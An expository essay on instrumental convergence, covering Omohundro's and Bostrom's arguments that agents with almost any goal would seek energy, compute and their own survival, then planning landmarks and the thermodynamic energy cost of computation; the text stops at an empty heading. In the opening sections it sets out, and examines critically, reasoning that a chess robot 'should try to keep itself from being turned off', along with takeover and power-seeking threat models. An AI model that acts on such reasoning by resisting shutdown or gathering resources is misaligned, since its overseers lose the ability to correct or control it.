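# Energy, Compute and Survival as Requirements for Any Agent's Goals

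## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, chiefly staying in operation and gathering energy, materials and computing power. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. It rests on the observation that a system with any goal needs physical resources to run and has to keep running until it finishes. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave the argument its first well-known form in *The basic AI drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named it in *The Superintelligent Will*.

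Omohundro's standard example is a robot that plays chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture he gave in Memphis in March 2008, said that even chess machines could do harm. Suppose the robot's only goal is to play and win chess. It cannot play if it is switched off, so letting anyone switch it off would be a very poor choice by the standard of that goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that the robot needs computing resources to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. An earlier article on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, also lists computing time and electrical power as things worth buying. These aims follow from what playing chess requires, although the designer wrote none of them into the goal.

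Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a conditional. If your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play any when you are turned off, then "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He draws this advice from the goal and the effect of being turned off, without assuming any fear of death. Omohundro recalled that his nine-year-old nephew followed the reasoning easily, while adults in his audiences stood up and shouted at him. Judging how far the argument applies to real machines is harder than following it, and requires more exact terms.

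### Agents, goals, resources and prerequisites

An *agent* is a system whose behaviour is well described as choosing actions for their expected effect on some goal. Omohundro used nearly the same definition in Memphis, and said he did not care whether the system consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. An animal or a company can be an agent in this sense, and a system needs no feelings or wishes to count as one. In the idealised case the agent picks the action

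$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability it assigns to outcome $o$ if it takes action $a$, and $U(o)$, its utility function, measures how good that outcome is by its goal.

No practical system carries out this calculation in full, but Omohundro expected advanced systems to approach it because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in a circle, spending time and energy on every leg. Competitors can also profit from such preferences by offering a series of trades that the agent accepts one at a time and loses on overall. The expected utility theorem, a result in economics, links avoiding such losses to behaving as if one maximised some utility function. Omohundro thought a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would repair these faults before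 anyone exploited them. The definition of an agent does not depend on his being right, since a system with a few circular preferences can still fit it well enough for prediction.

A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because it helps with something else. For the chess robot, winning is a final goal and money is an instrumental one. A *convergent instrumental goal* is an instrumental goal that serves a wide range of final goals. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in present-day societies because failing to file brings trouble that would interfere with most of their other goals. People file without feeling any urge to do so. Bostrom makes this point because Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives", which suggests a felt urge like hunger, although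 Omohundro defined the word only as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The two senses are easiest to confuse in the case of survival. Most people value staying alive for its own sake, but an artificial agent might place no final value on its own survival and still have reason to stay in operation, because doing so helps it achieve what it does value.

A *resource* is anything an agent can hold, spend or use that widens the set of actions open to it. This is close to the definition in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), where the actions available to an agent in each region of a model universe depend on the resources it allocates there. Besides fuel and raw material, resources in that model include technology, because some actions, such as turning one material into another, require the right machine.

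We call $x$ a *prerequisite* for goal $G$ in environment $E$ if every plan with any chance of achieving $G$ in $E$ uses $x$. Chess tutors are a resource for the chess robot because tuition opens up better play, but they are not a prerequisite, as electricity is, because the robot can win games without them. Prerequisites also depend on the environment. A robot with no battery has the wall socket as a prerequisite. Fitting a battery removes that prerequisite for as long as the charge lasts, though the robot still needs energy.

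### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. A very capable system might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. An argument about resources that covers such a system therefore cannot depend on what its goal is. There would be less need for this argument if intelligence brought particular goals with it, because one could then predict an advanced system's behaviour from those goals.

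Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which leaves open whether a wise or fully rational being would choose better goals. He describes three ways to predict what a very intelligent machine would do. If we know what its designers managed to build into it, we can predict from that. If we know it was copied from a human mind, we can expect it to keep human motives. If we know neither, we can ask which intermediate steps would make sense for almost any goal.

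Omohundro had been working on that last question for some years. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In the Memphis talk, his founding statement about physical needs was that AI systems will want to acquire matter, free energy, space and time, because a system with more of them can do better at almost any goal. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, unlike heat already spread evenly. These four resources count as basic because nearly every goal requires computation or physical action, and both use all four.

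The argument makes two claims, that an agent needs some resources to pursue its goals and that it would benefit from having more. These are different claims, since a robot may need electricity to play chess but gain nothing from a second power station. Omohundro tends to treat them as one. "Most goals require physical and computational resources", he wrote in 2013, and he added in the next sentence that more resources usually make better outcomes possible. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* does the same, calling matter and energy "indispensable for action" and then saying that the more of them an agent has, the better.

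Bostrom defines convergent instrumental values more cautiously, as those whose attainment would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realized across "a wide range" of final goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His informal introduction of the idea a few lines earlier is stronger, referring to "almost any" agent and "almost any" final goal. He names five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future can often act on that goal later if it still exists, so it has a reason now to try to survive. He also says that, given mature technology, space, time, matter and free energy could be processed to serve almost any goal.

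Bostrom's definition contains two claims. The *usefulness claim* is that having a given resource would help an agent achieve most goals. The *pursuit claim*, which is stronger, is that most capable agents would act to get that resource.

The word "implying" links the two claims, and critics dispute that step. Omohundro himself words the argument both as advice and as a forecast. In his one-sentence version of 2016, he says what a chess player "should" do, while in his 2008 talk he says that the robot "will act strongly" to prevent its destruction. The forecast follows from the advice only with some assumptions about the agent and its circumstances, which neither author lists in one place.

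### The premises

Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. Every agent is a physical system.
2. Achieving a goal takes physical inputs and time in operation.
3. Those inputs are limited, or somebody or something can cut them off.
4. A capable agent models this.
5. Securing the inputs is worth the cost, by the agent's own goals.

The conclusion is that capable agents with very different goals will pursue the same things, including energy, compute and their own continued operation. Compute is the capacity to carry out calculations, which comes from chips, power and cooling.

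The claim that every agent is a physical system comes from physics. An algorithm can win a chess game only when a physical system runs it, which takes energy. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) defines an agent as a physical system that has finite memory, uses energy to process information at a finite rate, and interacts with its surroundings through a channel of finite capacity. According to the paper, an agent without these bounds would need infinite energy and would have to be infinitely large.

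The need for inputs and time also comes mostly from physics and partly from engineering. Flipping a bit takes time and energy, and more energy allows a faster flip, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025). The engineering requirements depend on how a particular machine is built. Physics does not require a chess robot to have a metal arm or silicon chips, but a robot built to use them cannot play without them.

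The argument moves into economics with the premise that resources are limited or can be interrupted. A joule used for one calculation is not available for another, and other people have uses for it too. Interruption is a separate problem. A robot in a laboratory may have ample electricity, but the roboticist can still unplug it. The robot has access to power but no control over whether the power continues, and Omohundro's example is about control.

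Whether an agent models any of this is a question about its psychology, if machines can be said to have one. An ordinary chess program does not. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *the fantasies around basic ai drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, objects to Omohundro that such algorithms have no use or meaning outside the search space in which their designers defined the task. A chess program's search space consists of positions and moves, and does not include its power cable. Extra computing power would let the program look further ahead in the game but would not by itself give it any representation of its physical surroundings. Omohundro's robot needs a model of the world that includes itself, its plug and the person reaching for the plug. In the Memphis talk, Omohundro similarly limits his claims about self-modification to systems that can, to some degree, predict what their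 actions will lead to and reason about the results. The word "capable" in the premise expresses that condition, which Bostrom expects agents to meet more often as their intelligence rises.

The last premise belongs to decision theory, since it compares what an agent gains from securing a resource with what it gives up. One part of the comparison is a matter of simple mathematics. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of plans open to an agent now and $\Pi_2$ a larger set that includes all of them, and let $V(\pi)$ be the expected value of plan $\pi$ by the agent's goal. Then, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) spells out,

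$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi).$$

Gaining new options cannot lower the best value an agent can achieve, because the agent can always ignore them and do what it would have done anyway. This holds only if the old plans keep their value and getting the new options has no drawbacks. In practice, acquiring resources takes time, alters the environment and may provoke other people, so this result alone cannot show whether a resource is worth getting. The argument also needs the premise about the drawbacks of acquiring it. Bostrom grants that an agent without easy ways to acquire resources may often find that trying to acquire them isn't worthwhile.

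In the article for Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro describes the drives as economic, meaning that a system need not obey them but disobeying is costly. Because that cost depends on the system's own goals, a designer can try to change it. Omohundro suggests, for instance, building a system that assigns a low value to using any resources outside a fixed initial pool. More electricity would still let that system play more chess, but taking it from outside the pool would no longer be worthwhile.

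Even if every premise is granted, the conclusion covers only what agents will try to secure, not how they will go about it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain the difference with chess. Someone playing a far stronger program cannot predict its next move, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but can predict with great confidence that the program will win.

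## Why the requirements are said to belong to the world and not to the agent

A chess robot needs electricity because its motors and processor do not run without it. That is a fact about motors and processors, and it would still be true if the designer had wanted the robot to lose every game or to paint fences. People who say the requirements belong to the world and not to the agent mean facts like this one.

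Arbital is a website where the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained many of the field's ideas. Its article *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* describes reality as an enormous web of events joined by cause and effect. An event's instrumental value depends on what follows from it, so adding up such values makes no sense. For example, getting into a car is valuable because of the journey, and a total that includes both counts the journey twice.

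### Events that every path passes through

Events can be drawn as points, with arrows from causes to effects. An event is a prerequisite of the goal if every path from the agent's available actions to the goal passes through it. This definition does not depend on whether the agent likes the event or has ever thought about it.

The chess robot cannot win without electricity, but the power station runs without the robot's help, so the diagram has no arrow from the robot's actions to the electricity. The simplest fix is to let each point stand for a complete state of the world and each path for a possible course of events. A prerequisite is then a fact that is true in at least one state on every path that ends in the goal.

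Researchers who write planning software call such a fact a *landmark*. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, describe a planning task by a set of actions $A$, a set $I$ of facts true at the start and a set $G$ of facts that make up the goal. A fact $L$ is a landmark if, for every sequence of actions $\langle a_1,\dots,a_n\rangle$ that reaches the goal,

$$L \in \mathrm{Result}(I, \langle a_1,\dots,a_i\rangle) \quad \text{for some } 0 \le i \le n.$$

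*Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) still uses essentially this definition. Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate it with a toy world of stacked blocks. Block D sits on block C, and the goal includes putting C on block A. No plan can pick up C until D is off it, so "C is clear" is a landmark, although it is not part of the goal.

A landmark may no longer be one if the actions, the starting state or the goal changes. For example, if a new action could lift C onto A with D still on top of C, C would no longer have to be clear. Under the definition, every fact counts as a landmark when no plan reaches the goal, because there is no successful plan to serve as a counterexample. Facts true at the start also count, even irrelevant ones such as the colour of the table. To find out whether a starting fact matters, one can delete it and check whether some plan succeeds without ever making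 it true.

Checking for landmarks is hard even in toy worlds. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays fast as the task grows. Nobody can go through all the real-world plans for making paperclips, so a claim that every one of them needs energy has to rest on some general reason, such as a law of physics.

A requirement must lie on every path to a goal, which is a far stricter condition than lying on one. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal diagrams of an agent's decision and utility to prove that the agent can have an incentive to control a variable exactly when at least one path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. In one of their examples, a system recommends posts to earn clicks. It can pick posts that the user already likes, or it can shift the user's opinions so that clicks become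 easier to get. Changing the user's opinions is therefore useful to the system but not required.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of actual clicks. The system then gets no reward for changing the user's mind. This redesign changes the system's goal but not how persuadable people are, so an incentive depends on the goal as well as on the world.

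### Paperclips, diamonds and a button

Yudkowsky compares very different goals in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, including making paperclips, making diamonds and keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible. Paperclips and diamonds have almost nothing in common as finished objects, but their requirements overlap when traced backwards. A paperclip needs wire, which needs metal, which needs something to dig it up or salvage it. A diamond needs carbon and equipment that can turn it into crystal. The button needs a weight or a clamp and, over a long enough period, protection and repairs.

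| Earlier step | Paperclips | Diamonds | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | Yes | Yes | Yes, for pressing and repairs |
| Machinery that can move matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computation to choose the steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iron | Usual, but brass would do | No | No |
| Carbon | Only in steel clips | Always | No |
| Access to one particular object | No | No | Yes, the button |

All the goals share the first three rows because each goal involves rearranging matter, and an agent that chooses how to do so has to compute. The amounts they require differ. A brick might hold the button down for years with no further effort, while each new diamond takes more energy. The button-presser in the Arbital article builds fortresses and energy stores because its goal covers the longest possible time. An agent that wanted the button pressed only until Friday could use the brick.

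### Recognising a builder without knowing its purpose

Arbital then gives the example of landing on a distant planet and finding a structure of giant metal pipes, crossed by occasional superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. Even if you had no idea what the structure was for, you would conclude that somebody had built it, because moving materials and energy efficiently helps with a huge variety of projects, and natural mineral formations do not look like this. Yudkowsky allows that superconductors may not be the best way to carry energy, but he expects the best way to be much the same for a maker of diamonds as for a maker of paperclips.

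The inference is an ordinary application of Bayes' rule. Write $X$ for the cables and $Y$ for the builder's unknown goal. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{builder} \mid X)}{P(\text{no builder} \mid X)} = \frac{\sum_Y P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)}{P(X \mid \text{nature})} \times \frac{P(\text{builder})}{P(\text{no builder})},$$

where $P(Y)$ is the probability that a builder, if there is one, has goal $Y$. The sum runs over all the goals, so nobody has to know which one is right. If $P(X \mid Y)$ is about the same for every goal, the cables reveal almost nothing about which goal the builder had.

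Software that guesses people's goals from their actions relies on the opposite situation, where different goals often have different requirements. *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (2016) describes a method that tracks which landmarks, or necessary intermediate steps, a plan has reached and discards goals whose landmarks don't fit. For example, seeing someone buy flour narrows down their goal more than seeing them switch on the kitchen light, which they might do for many reasons.

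Predicting an AI system's behaviour is harder than inferring an agent in the alien example. There, one sees the means on a planet and infers an agent, whereas with AI one knows that there is an agent and wants to predict its means. Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand ever built superconducting cables and that geology never produced any. A cable would then be near-certain proof of a builder, but the next civilisation would probably not build any. Predicting an agent's means requires $P(X \mid Y)$, the probability of means $X$ given an agent $Y$, to be high in absolute terms. The alien example shows only that this probability is much higher than the chance of $X$ arising naturally.

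### Airline tickets and the class of best plans

None of this requires the agent to want the means for their own sake. Arbital gives the example of aeroplane passengers, who buy tickets because they want to go somewhere and expect the ticket to get them there. It contrasts this with a deliberately bad argument that, because nobody can board without buying a ticket, everyone on board must enjoy buying tickets and would probably buy another if offered one. Similarly, a chess program seems to protect its pawns, since losing them usually makes checkmate less likely, but it will sacrifice a pawn whenever that improves its chances.

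Yudkowsky allows exceptions. A perfectly calculating agent would seek information only when it expected to use it, but natural selection gave humans curiosity as a separate drive. He thinks some ways of developing AI could produce separate drives too, though the argument does not depend on this.

Yudkowsky's semi-formal definition shows what convergence depends on. It represents each goal as a short computer program that assigns a number to every outcome. It includes all such programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that a realistic amount of computing power could evaluate and plan with. For each of these goals $U_k$, $\pi_k$ is the plan with the highest expected utility that the agent can find. A class of plans $X$ is instrumentally convergent if at least 90 percent of the $\pi_k$ are in $X$.

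Nobody has carried out this count, and Arbital acknowledges that the 90 percent is arbitrary and the judgement intuitive. The result would also depend on what is counted. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so unless the filtering changes the proportions, most of the goals counted will be close to the 1,000-bit limit. These may not resemble the goals that anyone would build into a machine.

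The definition is about the best plan, so it is stricter than saying that $X$ would help. If you want to be in San Francisco, paying Yudkowsky $20,000 for a plane ticket is better than staying at home. But someone else sells the ticket for $400, so hardly any goal gives you a reason to buy his. "Acquire resources" passes this test more easily than "mine ore with pickaxes" because it covers so many methods that it is hard to imagine a better plan that uses none of them. The definition is looser than the landmark definition, since up to a tenth of the goals may have best plans that don't involve $X$.

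### Shared subtasks and general intelligence

Some writers on alignment go further and argue that the overlap between goals makes general intelligence possible. They start from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible task. On an arithmetic test, for example, a program that calculates correctly will score well if each right answer earns a point and badly if each right answer loses one. Averaged over both scoring rules, it has no advantage. Arithmetic is worth learning because correct sums help far more often than they hurt in real situations.

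Real tasks share steps, so a skill developed for one problem often works on others. If they didn't, each task would need its own algorithm and no system could be good at many of them. On this view, acquiring resources is one more common step, like arithmetic or recognising images. The same overlap makes AI worth building, since a program that could classify only one image would have little use. Designers therefore cannot remove every convergent behaviour and keep a useful general system. A sympathetic critic accepted this but pointed out that a task may need some resources without needing an unlimited amount, so designers can still try to limit how much a system takes.

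Another critic gave factoring large integers and playing Go as examples of tasks with no subgoal in common. On a Turing machine, an idealised computer, there are no resources to acquire for either task. A learner that favours simple hypotheses would still do better at both than one that tried programs at random, so the critic concluded that simplicity, rather than shared subtasks, explains general intelligence. The argument's author agreed that the best methods for the two tasks have little in common, but replied that both need a lot of computation and that people use computers for both.

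The reply is right about physical machines. A Turing machine has unlimited memory and needs no power, so it can't run short of computation. Real computers have finite memory and need power, whichever of the two tasks they are working on. This supports the idea that the requirement comes from the world. It gives much less support to the claim about intelligence, because two problems that need the same electricity can't necessarily be solved by the same methods.

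### What the world leaves for the agent to settle

Zack M. Davis called instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology", in a remark that opens Alexander Turner's post *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, supports a similar view with a thought experiment. He imagines picking a random plan from all those that one could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve something extraordinarily ambitious, such as running a fast simulation of a human brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that succeed at something so hard would gather resources and eliminate threats on the way. He holds that this is true of the plans themselves, whatever kind of agent produces them.

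*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make keeping one's options open the best policy for most goals. But the theorem assumes that agents choose optimally, and in his post Turner argues that some assumption about how agents choose is unavoidable. He imagines a hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. With only a few minutes, he cannot have both. Anyone in the building would face that trade-off, but the layout does not determine which door he takes. Bensinger's random draw is also an assumption about how an agent picks its plan, and an AI averse to lying would pick differently from one that hated people.

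A commenter answered Turner with the example of two containers of gas joined by a sliding door. Someone who tries to trap more than 55 percent of the particles on one side by closing the door will fail, because very few of the gas's possible arrangements are that uneven. Equipment that tracked the particles and moved the door very fast could succeed in principle, but the rarity of uneven arrangements still explains why ordinary attempts fail. The commenter left open whether AI plans resemble gas in this respect.

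The dispute makes little difference for strict prerequisites. If every successful plan requires something, the agent will need it whichever successful plan it picks, so predicting this doesn't require a theory of how the agent chooses. Turner's objection matters for things that most but not all successful plans include, and Bensinger's prediction is about such things.

### Three grades of requirement

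Some requirements are easier to remove than others. A *law-based requirement* follows from the laws of physics and holds under any technology. A *technology-based requirement* holds only while there is no substitute for current ways of making and running things. A *situational requirement* holds only in particular circumstances.

| Grade | Where it holds | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
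| Law-based | Every physically possible environment | Free energy to bend wire | Nothing an engineer could build |
| Technology-based | Environments limited to present methods | Advanced chips to run a large AI model | Different hardware that does the same work |
| Situational | The environment at hand | A wall socket for a robot with no battery | A battery |

Planning software can represent substitutes. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) uses *disjunctive landmarks*, sets of facts of which at least one must hold at some point in every plan. A robot may need mains power, a battery or a solar panel, but no particular one of them. Inventing a new source adds an option without removing the need for energy. Confusing a source with the need it meets makes the source look more necessary than it is, as when someone argues from the need for energy to a need for the electricity grid.

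A claim about "any agent" is safe only if the requirement follows from physical law. Most passengers need a ticket to board a plane, but the pilot doesn't. Running today's large models requires advanced chips, but a future machine might do the same work with something else. To show that such things bind every possible agent, an argument would have to show that no substitute could exist, which would make it an argument from physics.

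Even then, the class of goals matters. If an agent wants only that the Moon go on orbiting the Earth for another year, it can succeed by doing nothing, so its own supply of energy is irrelevant. If physics rules a goal out, every fact is a landmark for that goal, so the landmarks don't help us predict what the agent would seek. Physics supports the narrower claim that if a goal calls for a physical change that takes work and won't happen by itself, someone must supply free energy for it, though not necessarily the agent.

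The claim becomes weaker again when it is about what an agent will choose rather than what a goal needs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines three strengths of convergence for an agent that has a randomly generated goal and must choose between two options. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the other, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability one. Only absolute convergence comes close to a claim about "any agent", and Bostrom's definition claims less than that because it refers to a "wide range" of goals.

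### Older arguments of the same form

Philosophers drew conclusions from what all agents need long before anyone applied the idea to machines. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares several of these arguments with Bostrom's, including Immanuel Kant's case for a duty to help others. On a common reading, Kant reasons that people have limited bodies and minds, so they will sometimes need help, whatever their goals are. They therefore have a reason to want a world in which people are disposed to help one another, at least sometimes. The premise is not law-based, since it would not apply to a machine that could do everything for itself. Kant also does not conclude that people should secure as much help as they can get.

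John Rawls used the term *primary goods* for things, such as income and basic liberties, that a reasonable person would want whatever their conception of a good life. He asked what principles people would agree on if they did not know their own place in society, and argued that their interest in primary goods would lead them to guarantee certain rights and share economic gains on terms that protect everyone. In Sharadin's summary, people have reason to secure a minimally acceptable share. Rawls was working out fair terms for citizens who have to live together, so his argument does not predict what someone who could ignore everybody else would do.

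Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) is even closer to the argument about AI, because it starts from the necessary conditions of acting at all. Gewirth held that these are freedom and well-being, that every agent must therefore claim a right to them, and that consistency then requires the agent to grant others the same right. Alasdair MacIntyre objected to the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. The AI argument moves instead from an agent needing something to a prediction that the agent will seek it, which doesn't involve rights.

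The earlier arguments that Sharadin surveys have reassuring conclusions, about helping people or cooperating with them, while Bostrom's conclusion is that machines will take everything within reach. Sharadin thinks this alarming conclusion depends on an unstated comparison. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources rather than none, but that is dangerous only if those are the two options. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate levels would be dangerous much more often, but many goals don't provide one. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. An argument from prerequisites can establish only the first kind of reason, because buying the gum requires enough money to pay for it and no more.

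## Energy: what physics demands of anything that senses, computes and acts

Free energy is the clearest case of a requirement that follows from physical law, and for some tasks thermodynamics also gives the minimum amount. For computation, this minimum is extremely small and depends on how the agent uses its memory and how fast it works.

### Why energy runs out although none of it disappears

All the energy a chess robot draws from the wall socket ends up in the room, almost entirely as heat. The robot cannot run on that heat, even though the amount of energy is unchanged. An engine that runs on heat needs a temperature difference, such as that between hot steam and cold water, and none is left once the heat has spread through the room.

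Free energy measures what has been lost. For a system whose surroundings have temperature $T$, it is

$$F = U - TS,$$

where $U$ is the system's energy and $S$ is its entropy, which grows with the number of microscopic arrangements the system might be in. A process at constant temperature can deliver at most as much work as the drop in $F$. In the other direction, a task that raises the free energy of some object by $\Delta F$ takes at least that much work, whatever machine does it.

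The same formula applies to a computer's memory. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) writes it as $F = U - k_BT\ln 2\; H$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $H$ is the uncertainty about the memory's contents, in bits. A memory known to contain only zeros therefore has more free energy than one with the same energy but random contents.

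### Landauer's bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer used this link between information and heat to find the minimum energy needed to erase data. A stored bit is a physical system with two long-lived states, such as a tiny magnet that points up for 1 and down for 0. Suppose the bit is equally likely to be in either state, and a machine has to reset it to 0 using the same procedure in both cases.

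Before the reset the bit has two possible states, and afterwards it has one. Its entropy is $k_B$ times the natural logarithm of that number, so it falls from $k_B\ln 2$ to zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least $k_B\ln 2$. Heat $Q$ flowing into surroundings at temperature $T$ raises their entropy by $Q/T$. It follows that

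$$Q \ge k_BT\ln 2.$$

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to

$$1.38\times10^{-23}\times 300\times 0.693 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules per bit},$$

so one joule is enough to erase about $3.5\times10^{20}$ bits. The bit has the same energy before and after, so the machine has to supply the heat as work.

The energy requirement comes from losing information. If the bit were already known to be 1, the machine could flip it, and the flip could be undone later. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a hardware design for robots that plan ahead, applies this to a planner that overwrites its current state $Z_t$ with the next one, $Z_{t+1}$. Each step discards $H(Z_t\mid Z_{t+1})$ bits, the uncertainty that remains about the old state once the new one is known. Landauer's bound applies to that number of bits, which is zero if the old state can be worked out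 from the new one.

### How far chips and brains are from the bound

The basic operation of a neural network is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that a small digit-reading network needs 26,432 of these operations per image and that digital hardware uses about $5\times10^{12}\,k_BT$ to perform them. That is about 0.8 trillionths of a joule per operation, or about 270 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) assumes that the processors that train language models perform $2.5\times10^{11}$ operations per joule, which is about five times as much energy per operation.

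An operation on two 16-bit numbers handles more than one bit, so these ratios overstate the gap somewhat. For a single logic gate, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), which warns about AI's waste heat, estimates that the best current hardware typically uses $10^5$ times the minimum energy. Much of the excess arises because transistors switch by charging and discharging a small capacitance. A conventional gate moves millions of electrons, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*.

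The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At the Landauer minimum, that would be enough to erase roughly $7\times10^{21}$ bits a second. A processor with the efficiency that Takahashi and Hayashi assume would carry out $5\times10^{12}$ operations a second on the same power. We can't tell from these figures how close the brain is to the limit, because there is no agreed count of the bits it erases. Some parts of living cells do come close, such as ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions. Fiderer and colleagues cite work on ribosomes, which decode those instructions using an amount of energy within a factor of ten of Landauer's bound.

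### Can a computer avoid erasing anything?

The main objection to treating Landauer's bound as a minimum energy requirement for thinking is that computers don't have to erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, so the gate has lost information. A gate that keeps its inputs alongside the output loses none.

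Keeping everything would soon fill the memory with intermediate results. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this. The computer runs the program while recording every step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards until the record is gone. Only the input and the answer remain, and no step has erased anything. Such a reversible computer has no fixed minimum energy dissipation per operation.

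An analogue machine can reach the same result in another way. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, describes a network in which something like a spring enforces each relation between one layer and the next. For any input, the network has a single resting state, which gives the output. If the input changes slowly enough, the network moves from one resting state to the next with no work needed. Tkachenko concludes that Landauer's limit applies to memory with several long-lived states and not to computation as such.

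Both routes depend on going slowly. Reaching these limits requires the machine to stay in equilibrium throughout, so, as *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) points out, even an ideal computation costs more than the limit if it has to finish in a finite time. For the spring-like network, Tkachenko derives

$$E \ge d\,k_BT\,\Gamma\,\frac{\tau_L}{\tau},$$

where $d$ is the width of the network, $\Gamma$ measures how far the signal stands out from thermal noise, $\tau_L$ is a time set by the network's depth and materials, and $\tau$ is the time allowed. Halving the time doubles the minimum.

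Tkachenko simulated a small network of this type that read handwritten digits. When the input changed slowly, the work came within four percent of the theoretical minimum. When it changed too fast for the network to follow, the work fell again, but accuracy dropped to chance because the network never finished the computation.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that each step of reasoning requires a fixed amount of energy, but it applies much less to goals with deadlines. A robot playing against a chess clock cannot compute arbitrarily slowly, so each move requires some minimum energy above zero, although better hardware can keep lowering that minimum.

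### Blank memory supplied from outside

Bennett's method needs blank memory for the answer. Takahashi and Hayashi use a simple example to show how much this can hide. Let $Z$ be a string of $n$ bits that describes some feature of the agent's environment, and let $M$ be a register of $n$ bits, all set to zero. The agent applies the operation

$$(z, m) \;\mapsto\; (z,\; m \oplus z),$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Because $m$ starts as all zeros, the register ends up as a copy of $z$. Applying the operation a second time turns the copy back into zeros, so nothing has been lost and Landauer's bound does not apply. If the agent works slowly enough, the heat can be smaller than any amount one cares to name. The agent has gained up to $n$ bits of knowledge for almost nothing.

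The example works because somebody else prepared the register. If it had contained random data beforehand, setting it to zeros would have released at least $n\,k_BT\ln 2$ of heat, the amount the agent seemed to save. Ignoring that heat is like leaving a car's first full tank out of its running costs. The comparison is fairly close, since the formula for free energy implies that a machine can extract up to $k_BT\ln 2$ of work from each blank bit by letting it become random.

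With the memory included, the account balances. Takahashi and Hayashi give the heat released by a learner that gains $\Delta I$ bits about its environment as

$$Q \ge k_BT\ln 2\;\Delta I - T\,\Delta S,$$

where $\Delta S$ is the change in the entropy of the learner's own memory. In the example with the blank register, $\Delta S$ is large enough to cancel the first term. For an agent that keeps reusing the same memory, $\Delta S$ averages out to zero over time, and each new bit costs at least $k_BT\ln 2$.

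An agent could in principle clear a record without releasing heat, as long as the original is available to reverse the copying. A robot that has stored an image of a chessboard can do this only if the board has not changed. Once its opponent has moved, the robot can no longer compare the image with the old position, and clearing information it cannot reconstruct releases heat.

So the bound proves that an agent with limited memory needs a continuing supply of free energy to keep learning about a changing world. Fresh blank memory would also work, but that is a form of free energy. The proof does not cover an agent that finishes its task before its original memory is full, or one that doesn't need to learn anything to carry out its plan.

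The minimum energy for erasing information also doesn't imply that an agent needs a large energy supply. A robot that took in a gigabyte of new information every second for a hundred years and erased all of it at room temperature would need at least about 0.07 joules for the erasure. That is roughly the work needed to lift a 50-gram chess piece by 15 centimetres.

### What learning costs

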